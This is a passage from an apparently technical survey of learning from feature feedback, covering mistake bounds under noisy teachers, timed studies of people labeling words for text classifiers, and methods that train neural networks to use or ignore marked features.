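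Dasgupta and Sabato allow for such errors by assuming that the $m$ groups describe all but at most $k$ items. On these exceptions, the teacher may give any label and any feature. Exceptions can be mistakes by the teacher or awkward cases such as the penguin and the platypus. The learner can ignore obvious errors, such as a feature that does not separate the two animals being compared. The parameter $s$ is the largest number of exceptions for which the teacher names the same feature against the same remembered example. It is small when errors are scattered and equals $k$ when they all repeat one wrong feature.

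Dasgupta and Sabato show that if the learner keeps the error-free algorithm and treats every exception as a new group, a single exception can require more groups than there are features. Their example has $N$ yes-or-no features, and every item has label 0 except the item with "no" for every feature, which has label 1. Without the exception, one group is enough. With it, any group with label 0 needs one feature that separates all of its members from the exception. No feature does this for any two of the $N$ items that have exactly one "yes", so each of those items needs its own group. Including the exception's group, that makes at least $N+1$ groups. With 1,000 features, a single exception therefore raises the error-free bound of $m^2$ mistakes from one to about a million.

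Their algorithm, RobustDFF, avoids this by adding a condition to a rule only after the teacher has named the same feature in more than $s$ corrections of that rule. At most $s$ of those corrections can come from exceptions, so at least one is genuine, and the new condition is valid for the rule's whole group. With $s = 1$, the teacher would have to say "smaller than a cat" twice against the horse before the rule changed, and by assumption only one exception can produce that answer.

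Waiting does not help if the remembered example is itself an exception, such as a bat that the teacher has called a bird. RobustDFF still creates a rule for the bat but deletes it later. A genuine rule needs at most $m-1$ conditions, one for each other group, so a rule that has more must come from an exception, and the algorithm deletes it. It also deletes a rule if the corrections to it include more stray features than $k$ exceptions could account for.

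Genuine examples lead to at most $m$ rules and exceptions to at most $k$ more. Each rule produces at most $(s+1)(m-1)+k+1$ mistakes, and creating it takes one more, so the total is at most

$$(m+k)\big((s+1)(m-1)+k+2\big).$$

For five groups, the bound is 30 mistakes if there are no errors. With ten errors and $s = 1$, it is 300. If all ten can have the same wrong feature label, so that $s = 10$, it is 840. Each error adds 27 mistakes to the bound when errors are scattered and 81 when they repeat.

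### Deleting rules instead of waiting

Many of these mistakes come from the algorithm rather than from the errors in the feedback. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, returns to adding every condition at once and deletes any rule that reaches $m$ conditions. Each exception can create one bad rule or damage one good rule, but not both, so at most $k$ rules go wrong. Each of these produces about $m$ mistakes before the algorithm deletes it. The total is of order $m^2 + mk$, or about 70 for five groups and ten exceptions.

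The number $s$ no longer appears in the bound. Ten repetitions of one wrong feature add no more to it than ten different wrong features. But a teacher with a lasting misunderstanding will keep repeating the error, so $k$ grows for as long as the learning continues.

Sabato also gives an algorithm for which each error adds only a constant number of mistakes, provided that each group has its own label. When an item with a known label fits no rule, the label identifies the rule that should have covered it, so the algorithm can remove one bad condition instead of discarding the whole rule. The expected number of mistakes is at most $2m(m-1)+6k$. For five groups and ten errors, the bound is 100, which is no improvement on the simpler algorithm. For 50 groups and 1,000 errors, it is about 11,000, compared with about 52,000 for the simpler algorithm. Sabato's paper leaves open whether a similar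 bound is possible when groups share labels.

If items arrive at random and 1% of them are exceptions, no bound of order $m^2 + mk$ can bring the mistake rate down to 1%. With five groups, it allows a long-run rate of about 5%. Sabato proves that another method can get arbitrarily close to 1%:

1. The learner collects features from the teacher's corrections and keeps those that come up often enough.
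2. It then ignores further feature feedback, collects output labels on new items, and finds the list of rules that fits them best using only the features it kept.
3. It uses those rules from then on.

A wrong feature that the teacher names repeatedly will get onto the list of candidates, but using it doesn't help the learner unless it also fits the output labels. The method needs a very long stream of items and a search for which Sabato has no efficient algorithm. To get within one percentage point of the exception rate with five groups, the proof requires on the order of 600 million items, ignoring constants and logarithms.

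### When each error costs many mistakes

Bar Oz and colleagues study how many mistakes faulty feedback can cause for any set of possible teachers, not just those described by groups with exceptions. When all the feedback is correct, the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes, where $d$ is the discriminative feature feedback dimension. They then allow up to $k$ faulty rounds, in which the label, the feature or both may be wrong.

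A simple method works for every set of teachers. The learner runs the best error-free algorithm until it has made $d+1$ mistakes. With correct feedback it would make at most $d$, so the feedback in at least one of those rounds was faulty, and the learner starts over. It restarts at most $k$ times, so it makes at most $(k+1)d+k$ mistakes. For $d = 10$ and $k = 20$, this is 230. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that for some sets of teachers no method can do much better, because an opponent can force at least $(k+1)d-k-2$ mistakes, or 188 in this example, even if the learner makes random choices.

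Errors in output labels are much cheaper. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, prove that the best learner's expected number of mistakes is

$$k + \Theta\big(\sqrt{kd}+d\big),$$

where $d$ is now the Littlestone dimension, the corresponding error-free mistake bound for output labels. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the expression in brackets is correct only up to constant factors. If those factors were 1, the result for $d = 10$ and $k = 20$ would be about 44. The constants are known when the learner has a finite list of candidate rules. With 1,024 candidates, the Littlestone dimension is at most 10, and a bound that Filmus and colleagues cite gives about 37 expected mistakes for $k = 20$.

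In these examples, one more error in the feedback leads to about ten more mistakes with feature feedback and between one and two more with output labels. A learner with only output labels can give every candidate rule a weight and reduce it whenever the rule disagrees with a label. A wrong label then lowers the correct rule's weight once, and later labels can make up for it. With feature feedback, later corrections may not make up for an error this way, because several corrections may have to fit together before any is useful.

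### Hiding the rule in pieces

Bar Oz and colleagues build their worst case from secret sharing, a technique from cryptography for splitting a secret into pieces. To split a number between several people so that any two can recover it, someone can draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and give each person one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the number. One point reveals nothing, because for every possible number there is a line that passes through both it and the point. With a curve of higher degree in place of the line, recovering the number takes $d$ points, and $d-1$ points still reveal nothing. (The actual scheme does this in modular arithmetic.)

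In the construction, the secret is the complete labeling rule, written as a number. Each remembered example with true label 1 has its own curve that hides this number. When the learner wrongly predicts 1 and cites such an example, the feature the teacher names contains one point on that example's curve. After $d$ mistakes that cite the same example, the learner can work out the rule. The learner cannot combine points from different examples, because they lie on different curves.

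In a faulty round, the teacher gives label 1 to an item whose true label is 0. That item also has a curve, but the number hidden in it is meaningless. With fewer than $d$ points, the learner cannot tell this curve from a genuine one, so it can make $d$ mistakes before it finds out the example is useless. An opponent can do this with $k$ examples in turn, and the learner then needs another $d$ mistakes to recover the secret from a genuine example, for a total of about $(k+1)d$ mistakes.

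This also rules out a general no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose mistake rate approaches the rate of faulty rounds as the number of rounds grows. Suppose $d = 10$ and about 2.5% of rounds are faulty. Over 4,000 rounds, 99 are faulty and the opponent can force at least 899 mistakes, a rate of about 22%. The gap between the mistake rate and the fault rate does not close in longer runs. With output labels and a Littlestone dimension of 10, the mistake rate would approach 2.5%.

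### When errors outweigh the saving

The comparison between 188 and roughly 44 mistakes is between two problems that would be equally hard without errors, not between two kinds of feedback on one problem. In the secret-sharing problem, the labels follow no pattern that a learner could extend to new items, so a learner with only output labels would have to keep guessing, which is far worse than making even 230 mistakes. In general, discriminative feature feedback includes the correct label, so a learner could ignore the features and do as well as it would with output labels alone. Errors can remove the advantage of feature feedback, but they make a learner do worse than it would with output labels alone only if it relies too much on the features.

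The earlier example of a secret digit position shows how quickly the advantage of feature feedback can shrink. With a million positions and no errors, feature feedback guarantees at most one mistake and output labels at most 19. With 20 faulty rounds, the restart method guarantees at most 41 mistakes, compared with about 47 for output labels under the bound that Filmus and colleagues cite. Both figures are upper bounds, so the gap between the best achievable numbers may be larger.

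A feature error does less harm when each correct feature is useful by itself. With $m$ groups, for example, "lives in water" improves a rule even if the learner never hears another feature. The error-free bound is of order $m^2$, but each feature error adds only about $m$ mistakes. For ten groups, that is around 10 mistakes per error, whereas an error could add around 100 in a secret-sharing problem with the same error-free bound. If the features add nothing to the labels, a feature error adds no more mistakes than a label error, but the features also don't prevent any mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties of a problem determine how many mistakes an error adds in general. Noise is also a problem for other kinds of feedback. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) studies a weaker form of feedback on the output and finds that noise can make even a choice between two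 candidate rules unlearnable.

The worst case also needs a very unusual teacher. The features in the secret-sharing problem have the form "is item 37 or item 5,204", where the second number encodes a point on a curve. The opponent is adaptive, choosing each label and feature in light of the learner's earlier predictions. In the proof, it counts an example as faulty only after the learner has collected $d$ points from it. Human errors are unlikely to track a learner's predictions so closely. Bar Oz and colleagues do not settle whether an opponent who had to choose the errors in advance could do as much damage.

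With human teachers, a more realistic danger is a repeated error that cannot be detected from the output labels. Sabato's method for random streams tolerates repeated wrong features because it checks the candidates against output labels. That check would fail on the toy images from *Right for the Right Reasons*, because the corner rule and the top-row rule both fit every label. If the annotator wrongly said that the top row was irrelevant, the network would learn the corner rule and still classify every image correctly.

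## Timed studies of people who label words for text classifiers

The proofs leave out the annotator's time. Researchers have measured it mainly in text classification, where the features are words that a person can read and judge one at a time. Most of the studies date from 2006 to 2012 and involved fewer than ten people, though one recruited 180.

### Five words in the time of one document

In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) timed six graduate students and two employees of an IT company on five classification tasks. Two tasks were to tell similar newsgroups apart, baseball from hockey and cars from motorcycles. The other three were to decide whether a text was about company earnings, Middle East politics or Hurricane Mitch.

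For each task, Raghavan and colleagues used the full set of labeled documents to find the 20 words or short phrases that best predicted the class, then mixed them with much weaker ones. Participants saw these one at a time and marked each as relevant or as "not relevant/don't know". They labeled documents only afterwards, so reading the documents could not help them judge the words.

Labeling a word took 2.8 seconds on average, while labeling a document took 14.3 seconds, about five times as long. But participants rated documents easier to label, giving them 4.2 and words 3.8 on a scale where 5 meant very easy.

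Participants found 65% of the words on the list of 20 (their recall), and 58% of the words they marked as relevant were on it (their precision). When a classifier trained on 50 documents ranked the words, its recall was 38% and its precision 35%. A person would take about 12 minutes to label those 50 documents. The comparison somewhat favors the participants, because they chose from a short selection that contained all 20 words, while the classifier presumably had to pick them out of the whole vocabulary.

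Participants also largely agreed with each other. Their kappa averaged 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and ranged from 0.50 for earnings to 0.86 for Hurricane Mitch. However, participants who agree can still make the same errors.

One participant had no background in finance and often confused earnings reports with reports of acquisitions. She still found 14 of the 20 words for earnings and wrongly marked only five others. To mark "shares" as relevant, she only had to see that the word helps separate some kinds of news from others, not which kind it belongs to. People can therefore label features usefully even when they cannot reliably sort whole documents into the same categories.

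Judging words without their context also causes errors. One participant passed over "ct" and only later, when reading the documents, realized that it stood for cents. Poulis and Dasgupta avoided this problem by having their five annotators pick words while they labeled documents. In four of the five classes, the chosen words pointed to the right class more often than the other words did, by 13 to 24 percentage points. The exception was the for-sale class described earlier, where some annotators had the wrong class in mind, an error that seeing words in context does not correct.

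### How much the words improved the classifier

Raghavan and colleagues simulated the training sessions from judgments they had already collected, rather than having people train a classifier live. In each round, a program labeled the document the classifier was least certain about, a strategy called uncertainty sampling. It then went through ten candidate words and marked those that a participant had earlier called relevant. The classifier multiplied the counts of marked words by ten, the same technique as the lighter penalty Poulis and Dasgupta later analyzed.

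The simulation made it possible to repeat each session many times. It also treated a word as unmarked if the participant had never seen it, so it may understate what a live annotator would contribute.

The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines its precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Task | 7 documents | 7 documents and words | 22 documents | 22 documents and words |
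|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Ten news topics (average) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Labeling words helped every time when the number of labeled documents was the same, but it also took time. The sessions started with two labeled documents, so by the seventh document the simulated annotator had gone through five rounds of ten words. At the measured speeds, going through 50 words and labeling seven documents takes about four minutes. A person who labeled only documents could label about 17 in that time.

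The table has no column for 17 documents, but on four of the five tasks for which participants had judged the words, 22 documents alone gave an F1 score 0.03 to 0.11 higher than seven documents with words. The words may have saved little or no time on those four tasks.

Hurricane Mitch is the clear exception, at 0.60 against 0.08. The hard part is telling this hurricane from others. "Storm" appears in half of the documents about Mitch, but also in three quarters of those about another hurricane in the same collection. "Mitch" appears in 42% of the documents about Mitch and in none about the other hurricane. A person knows at once that the name matters, while a classifier with a handful of labeled documents has little evidence for preferring it to "storm".

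An annotator can also save time by stopping early. For Hurricane Mitch, asking about words only in the first ten rounds gave nearly all the benefit. The word "car" came up in every session on cars and motorcycles, and in 70% of them it came up in the first round. Raghavan and colleagues also expected people to judge words faster from a list than one at a time.

The ten news topics are weaker evidence about people, because the words came from written topic descriptions and not from participants. A second measure, the speed of learning over the first 42 documents, is 0 if the classifier learns no faster than from labeling random documents and 1 if it is as good from the start as a classifier trained on 1,000 documents. With the words, this score fell from 0.14 to 0.11 on the news topics but rose on each of the other five tasks, for example from 0.10 to 0.36 for earnings.

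### Training a classifier with no labeled documents

Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, used feature labels in place of output labels instead of adding them. A generalized expectation criterion is a term in the training objective that states what the model's predictions should look like on average over some set of inputs. To separate baseball posts from hockey posts, the method works as follows:

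1. The annotator labels "puck" as a hockey word. (This is more specific than the marks in the 2006 study, which only said that a word was relevant.)
2. The program turns the label into a target, which is that 90% of the documents containing "puck" should be about hockey and 10% about baseball. The 90% is a rule of thumb that the program applies to every labeled word.
3. The classifier predicts a class for each unlabeled document that contains "puck", and the program averages these predictions.
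4. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to bring the average closer to the target, for all labeled words at once.

The distance between target and average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\hat p_k(y)$ is the target share of class $y$ among documents that contain word $k$, and $\tilde p_k(y)$ is the classifier's average prediction for them, the distance is

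$$D(\hat p_k\,\|\,\tilde p_k) = \sum_y \hat p_k(y)\,\log\frac{\hat p_k(y)}{\tilde p_k(y)}.$$

An untrained classifier that gives hockey a probability of 50% on the "puck" documents is at a distance of 0.37. At 80% the distance is 0.04, and at 90% it is zero. Training minimizes the sum of these distances over the set $K$ of labeled words, plus the usual squared penalty on the weights $\theta_j$:

$$\sum_{k\in K} D(\hat p_k\,\|\,\tilde p_k) + \sum_j \frac{\theta_j^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

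The penalty extends the labels to words that nobody labeled. Suppose "goal" often appears in the same posts as "puck". With $\sigma = 1$, a weight of 2 on "puck" and none on "goal" adds 2 to the penalty. A weight of 1 on each has the same effect on posts that contain both words once, but adds only 1. Training therefore gives "goal" some weight too, so the classifier can recognize hockey posts that mention goals but never pucks.

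In a simulation with all 20 newsgroups, Druck and colleagues compared this method with a version that could put weight only on labeled words. Allowing weight on other words too raised the F1 score from 0.585 to 0.667.

The target applies to the average, not to each document. A baseball post that mentions a puck can still count as baseball if its other words outweigh that one. A rule that assigns every document containing "puck" to hockey would mislabel that post.

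### One minute of words against ten minutes of documents

Druck and colleagues then timed three people, who each labeled 100 words and 100 documents for three pairs of classes: IBM or Mac computers, medicine or space, and baseball or hockey. They could skip any item. The program chose the words in advance by grouping the unlabeled documents into topics and taking the most prominent words from each, and it chose the documents one by one with uncertainty sampling. The classifier trained on labeled documents also learned from the unlabeled ones, so both methods could use the same text.

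On the IBM and Mac posts, one minute of labeling words produced a classifier with 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labeling documents produced one with 77%. For one participant, half a minute of labeling words produced a more accurate classifier than 12 minutes of labeling documents. Another participant reached 90% accuracy on baseball and hockey after labeling words for 90 seconds, while the same time spent labeling documents produced a classifier with around 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

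These are the most favorable cases. Across all nine combinations of person and task, labeling words was 3.7 times as fast as labeling documents, and the final classifiers were about 1% more accurate.

This is the clearest test of whether feature labels can replace output labels, because the classifier trained on words used no output labels and the test compared the two methods by time spent labeling. Participants also labeled the documents after practicing on the words, which favored the documents. But the test had only three participants. The accuracy of the classifier trained on documents also jumped sharply from one half-minute to the next, so the most striking ratios depend partly on the moment of comparison.

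The classes were also unusually easy to describe in single words. For the computer task, the only words that all three participants labeled were "hp", "dos", "ibm", "apple" and "mac", two of which are the names of the classes.

Druck and colleagues compared the word labels with those of a program that had access to the correct class of every document and labeled only the strongest words. Participants labeled 96% of the words the program labeled, but 38% of their labels were on words it had rejected or labeled differently. Most of these extra words were moderately relevant. The classifiers did well despite them, which suggests that the method tolerates labeling errors, at least mild ones like these.

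Labeling words should save even more time when each output takes a lot of work to label. In *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009) studied the task of dividing an apartment advertisement into fields such as rent, contact details and neighborhood. An output label for this task has to cover every token, meaning every word or punctuation mark. People needed about 0.7 seconds per token, so labeling 22 advertisements with 2,540 tokens would take half an hour. A model trained on that many labeled advertisements reached only 66% accuracy.

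To label a feature in this task, an annotator might mark the word "call" as indicating contact details. This took about four seconds, or two if the annotator skipped the word. In one example session, ten such labels raised the model's accuracy from 46.5% to 60.5%. Three people then spent ten minutes labeling features and ten minutes labeling texts, one with the advertisements and two with bibliographic references. All three produced a better model by labeling features.

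The ten minutes do not include the time the computer spent retraining the model. Retraining took four to six minutes on average after every two minutes of feature labeling, and only slightly less after labeling texts, so an annotator with nothing else to do would have spent most of the session waiting.

### Letting annotators choose what to label

*Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) introduces DUALIST, a system that retrains quickly enough for people to work with it continuously. The screen shows documents on the left and a column of suggested words for each class on the right. Annotators can label either, or type in words the system has not suggested.

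DUALIST uses naive Bayes, a classifier that counts how often each word occurs in each class. When an annotator labels a word, DUALIST adds 50 imaginary occurrences of it to the count for that class. It then uses the word labels to estimate the classes of the unlabeled documents, and adds the words in those documents to the counts at a tenth of the normal weight.

The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the labels. Settles gave several methods the same ten words per class, which a program had selected as the most informative. On baseball and hockey, DUALIST's method reached 97% accuracy, while an older method, generalized expectation criteria, stayed at 50%. On the computer posts, they reached 90% and 51%. The older method often did better once there were more than about 30 word labels, which fits its good results in the 2008 study, but with very few labels it could gain almost nothing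 from correct feature feedback.

Five members of Settles's research group then used DUALIST for six minutes on each of three tasks, which were to sort university web pages by type, science posts by newsgroup, and film reviews into positive and negative. They also did each task with two versions of the system that accepted only document labels, one with uncertainty sampling and one with random documents. In 13 of the 15 trials, the full system learned faster than both. The comparison is fair by time, but the full system combined word labels with document labels, so the study doesn't test replacing one with the other.

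In one of the two exceptions, the annotator labeled only four words in the film reviews and ignored all of the system's suggestions. In the other, 71% of the annotator's word labels were for course pages, and some were misleading, such as "instructor", which also appears on faculty members' pages. The resulting classifier assigned too many pages to the course class. In both trials, the full system still did about as well as the versions with document labels only, so the poor word labels removed its advantage without doing clear harm.

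Annotators took 3.2 seconds on average to label a suggested word, 5.9 to type in a new one, and 10.8 to label a document. They spent most of the first three minutes on words, then turned increasingly to documents. Settles attributes this to the most obvious words running out early. This is consistent with the Hurricane Mitch simulation, in which words stopped helping after ten rounds.

### Ordinary annotators

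All five of Settles's participants were computer science researchers, who may have had a good sense of which words would help a classifier. Settles and Zhu (2012), in *Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers*, therefore repeated two of the tasks with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 75 people for the science newsgroups and 105 for the film reviews, and kept 171 after removing four apparent spammers and people who had technical problems. Each person used only one version of the system, so nobody had practice from another version.

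On the science newsgroups, the people with the full system trained significantly better classifiers than either group that labeled only documents, and the difference appeared after about four minutes. On the film reviews, the groups' classifiers did not differ significantly after ten minutes, and the average classifier from the full system seemed slightly worse than the one from uncertainty sampling. But the best quarter of those with the full system did much better than the people who could label only documents.

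Settles and Zhu looked for what these successful annotators had done differently. Of the 32 people who used the full system on film reviews, 11 typed no words of their own, 13 typed between 1 and 15, and eight typed between 21 and 62. The last group trained the best classifiers. In a regression, each typed word was associated with 0.2 percentage points higher accuracy, or about six points for 30 words. The number of suggested words that a person labeled had no detectable effect.

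On the science newsgroups, annotators who spread their word labels evenly over the four classes tended to do better. This balance was the main predictor of performance, though the statistical evidence for it was weak. The pattern fits the earlier case of the researcher who labeled mostly words for course pages.

These are correlations among a few dozen people. Someone who types in 30 words about films may know more about films or be trying harder, so telling other annotators to do the same might not help them. But the result suggests that the benefit of feature feedback varies widely between annotators.

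It also shows that simulated annotators can be misleading. *Active Dual Supervision* (Melville and Sindhwani, 2009) used the same collection of film reviews, with a program as the annotator. The program knew the correct class of the 1,000 most informative words and answered "don't know" for the rest. The system reached 77% accuracy after 500 carefully chosen questions about words and documents, but needed more than 4,000 when the questions were random.

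Time explains part of the contrast with the crowd workers. About a third of the 500 questions were about documents, so at the speeds Settles measured, a person would need around 50 minutes to answer them, but the workers had ten. The learning algorithm is a less likely cause, because Settles found the two algorithms about equally accurate on these reviews when given the same word labels. The remaining difference is that the program never mislabeled or overlooked a word it was asked about.

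Simulations can also err in the other direction. When Settles made a program label 100 words per class in a collection of news articles, the extra labels lowered accuracy because the program had run out of good words and was labeling "south" as a sign of corporate acquisitions. A person would probably have stopped before then.

### Why topics are easier than opinions

The film reviews gave weaker results than the newsgroups in more than one study, probably because no short list of words defines a positive review. Arora and Nyberg (2011), in *Assessing Benefit from Feature Feedback in Active Learning for Text Classification*, used a simulation to estimate how many words a classifier needs to come within 5% of its best performance. It needed about eight words, such as "professor" and "faculty", to recognize the home pages of faculty members, and about 36 to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

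Arora and Nyberg then assumed that marking the relevant features in a document doubles the time spent on it, and compared labeling a set number of documents with labeling half as many and marking their features. Feature feedback raised the F1 score by 11.9 points on the web pages and 8.0 points on the film reviews. Both figures are upper limits, because the simulation supplied as much information about each feature as the entire labeled collection contained. Arora and Nyberg also describe an earlier analysis of 358 classification tasks, in which the benefit of feature feedback fell as the number of words needed for classification rose, with a correlation of −0.65.

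In the 2008 study, having the system propose the words creates another difficulty. Topics that software finds in newsgroup posts tend to match the classes, so their most prominent words are worth labeling, but the topics it finds in film reviews are more likely to be genres or plots.

Druck and colleagues simulated an annotator who labeled only strongly predictive words. Given 50 words from the topics of the film reviews, the annotator labeled fewer than five on average, and the resulting classifier was only as good as one trained on 20 labeled reviews. When the system instead proposed the 50 most predictive words, the classifier matched one trained on 150 labeled reviews. For baseball and hockey, using topic words instead of the most predictive words lowered the F1 score only from 0.954 to 0.915.

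The annotator had the same knowledge in both conditions, so the main obstacle on the film reviews was that the system presented the wrong words for labeling. This may also explain why the successful crowd workers were those who entered words they had chosen themselves.

### Changing the features of a trained model

In the studies so far, people labeled words while the classifier still had few labeled documents or none. Other tools let a person look at a working model and change which features it uses. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied such changes in a sentiment classifier, with human participants and simulations. On average, the changes did not improve the model, and they could make it worse on new texts by overfitting it to the examples at hand.

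The word "local" in the title suggests a plausible cause. Suppose a user sees that the model has misjudged a review because of the word "predictable" and removes the word from the model. This corrects the prediction for that review, but "predictable" may have helped the model classify hundreds of reviews the user never looked at. Even if each repair looks sensible, a series of them can leave the model fitted to the reviews the user happened to inspect and less accurate overall.

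A related problem arises when the interface suggests features based on the training data. A word may be common in the positive reviews by coincidence. If the system therefore suggests it as a positive word and the user agrees because it looks plausible, the same coincidence is counted twice, once in the output labels and once as supposedly independent human knowledge. Words that users think of themselves don't have this problem, as long as they come from general knowledge of the subject and not from the training examples on the screen.

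### The cost of labeling today

The classifiers in the timed studies start training with no information about language, so labels for five or ten good words could improve them a lot. The same labels might add much less to a model that has already learned from other text which words are associated with hockey.

Language models have also changed how much human time output labels require. The argument for labeling words assumed that a person would otherwise have to read each document, at 11 to 14 seconds apiece. A current language model can sort newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey from a one-sentence instruction, without any labeled examples. It can also list the words that indicate each class. For a task like this, knowing that a document takes five times as long to label as a word no longer helps much in estimating the total human time, because a person may not need to label either.

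Human time is still scarce when the classes depend on something only one person knows. Raghavan and colleagues had such uses in mind in 2006, including personal news filters and email folders. A user who wants to see every message about a house purchase could name the street and the lawyer in a few seconds, and no language model could guess either from the instruction "find important email". But the timed experiments all used public categories with known answers, which made the classifiers easy to score, so they did not measure how quickly or accurately people can name the features behind their own preferences.

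## Experiments that train neural networks to use the marked features

In a classifier that counts words, one weight belongs to "puck", so a label on that word identifies exactly which weight to adjust. A deep network has no separate weight for that word. It converts each word or pixel into a list of numbers and, in each layer, mixes that list with the lists for everything around it. The same millions of weights contribute to the effect of "puck" and of every other word. To make a network use or ignore a feature, a developer has to change its training inputs or penalize how its output responds to them.

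### Deleting the marked words

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, paired each film review with copies from which they had deleted one rationale. If an annotator marks "the romance was enchanting" as a reason to see the film, a good classifier should be less confident that the review is positive once the phrase is gone. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a kind of linear classifier. For a review $x$ with label $y$ (+1 for positive, −1 for negative) and a copy $v$ without one of its rationales, they added the constraint

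$$y\,(w\cdot x - w\cdot v) \ge \mu,$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $\mu$ is the least that a rationale should contribute to the score. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5, and a positive review scores 1.2 with the phrase and 1.1 without it. The phrase contributes only 0.1, so training raises the weights on its words. Training can still violate the constraint, at a cost, if the output labels pull strongly the other way.

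One of the three researchers marked rationales in 1,800 reviews, with an average of between eight and nine per review. With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. The rest of the text still mattered, since a classifier given only the rationales did worse than one given only the text around them.

Zaidan and colleagues also timed four annotators, who took between half a minute and 1.7 minutes on average to label a review. When they also marked rationales, three of them took roughly twice as long and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. At twice the time per review, labeling 800 reviews with rationales takes as long as labeling 1,600 without. The classifier reached 89.3% accuracy with the 800 marked reviews and 88.5% with the 1,600 unmarked ones, a difference of less than two reviews in the 200-review test set. Marking rationales in only 400 of the 800 reviews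 gave 89.2% in three quarters of the time. For the fourth annotator, 800 marked reviews would take as long as 3,600 unmarked ones, so the rationales might not have been worth the extra time.

The same words can also support opposite labels. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, while another marked part of the same sentence as a reason to call it negative.

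The constraint only compares two scores, so in principle it could train any model. But deleting a phrase only removes a few counts from a linear classifier's input, whereas a neural network receives a sentence with missing words, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

### Penalizing sensitivity

The penalty that Ross and colleagues applied to the corner pixels leaves the inputs as they are. Training minimizes

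$$\sum_{n} E_n \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,S_{nd}^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad\text{where } S_{nd}=\sum_{k}\frac{\partial \log p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}.$$

The first term trains the network to give right answers. Its error $E_n$ for each example $n$ is $-\log$ of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The second term trains the network to have the right reasons by penalizing its sensitivity to features that the annotator marked as irrelevant. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the annotator marked feature $d$ as irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative $S_{nd}$ is the network's sensitivity to that feature, where $x_{nd}$ is the feature's value and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

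Suppose a model has two classes and two inputs, the shape of a digit and the brightness of a patch, and both inputs equal 1 for some image. One version of the model puts a weight of 4 on the patch and none on the shape, and another does the reverse. Both give the correct class a probability of 98.2%, so the first term is 0.02 for both, and training on the output label alone would not favor either. If the annotator has marked the patch as irrelevant, the derivative for the patch version is $4\times(1-2\times0.982)=-3.86$, and its square is 14.9. Leaving out the small-weights term, which is the same for both, the loss with $\lambda_1=1$ is 14.9 for the patch version and 0.02 for the shape version.

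Ross and colleagues penalize sensitivity to irrelevant features instead of rewarding sensitivity to relevant ones because nobody knows how sensitive a network should be to a relevant feature. For example, a network that is rightly certain of a digit should barely react to a slight change in one pixel, even a relevant one.

The strength $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose by the usual method, accuracy on held-out data. Held-out data from the same source contains the same spurious feature, so accuracy can be highest with no penalty at all. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are of similar size.

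The network had scored 55% on the handwritten digits with gray patches. Marking the patches as irrelevant raised its accuracy to 96%, the same as on clean images. In another test, four measurements of iris flowers were added to records of breast tumors. The network scored 92%, but only 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. With the penalty applied to those measurements, its accuracy was almost the same with or without them.

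The effect on how many examples the network needed depended on which rule the marks left for it to learn. On the toy images, marking everything except the corners as irrelevant let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. Marking only the corners as irrelevant made the network less accurate until it had enough data. The remaining rule, that the top row shows three different colors, was probably harder to learn because it can be met in 24 ways, while the corners can match in only four.

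In explanatory interactive learning, a person repeatedly inspects and corrects a network. The developer shows the person a saliency map, an image that highlights the regions to which the network's output is sensitive. The person marks the regions that should not matter, and training continues with a penalty on sensitivity to them. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes a spurious feature that researchers found in networks trained to detect leaf disease. The networks relied on the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so they did poorly outside the laboratory.

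Ross and colleagues also propose a version for cases where nobody knows which features are spurious. They train a network, mark the features it was most sensitive to as irrelevant, and train again. On the digits with patches, one repetition restored accuracy on clean images. An expert still has to decide which of the resulting networks uses the right rule, but this takes one judgment per network instead of one per image.

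### Editing an input until its label changes

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to rewrite inputs instead of marking them. The workers turned positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review, they changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and three stars to eight.

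Each pair of original and edited reviews also marks which features matter, because the worker changed only the words that matter to the label. Among the original reviews, for instance, "horror" appeared more often in negative ones, and a linear classifier learned to use it. Workers left the word in place because it expresses no opinion. Once the edited copies were added to the training data, "horror" appeared about equally often in both classes and no longer predicted the label. Ordinary training on the combined data therefore removes the association without a penalty or a special method.

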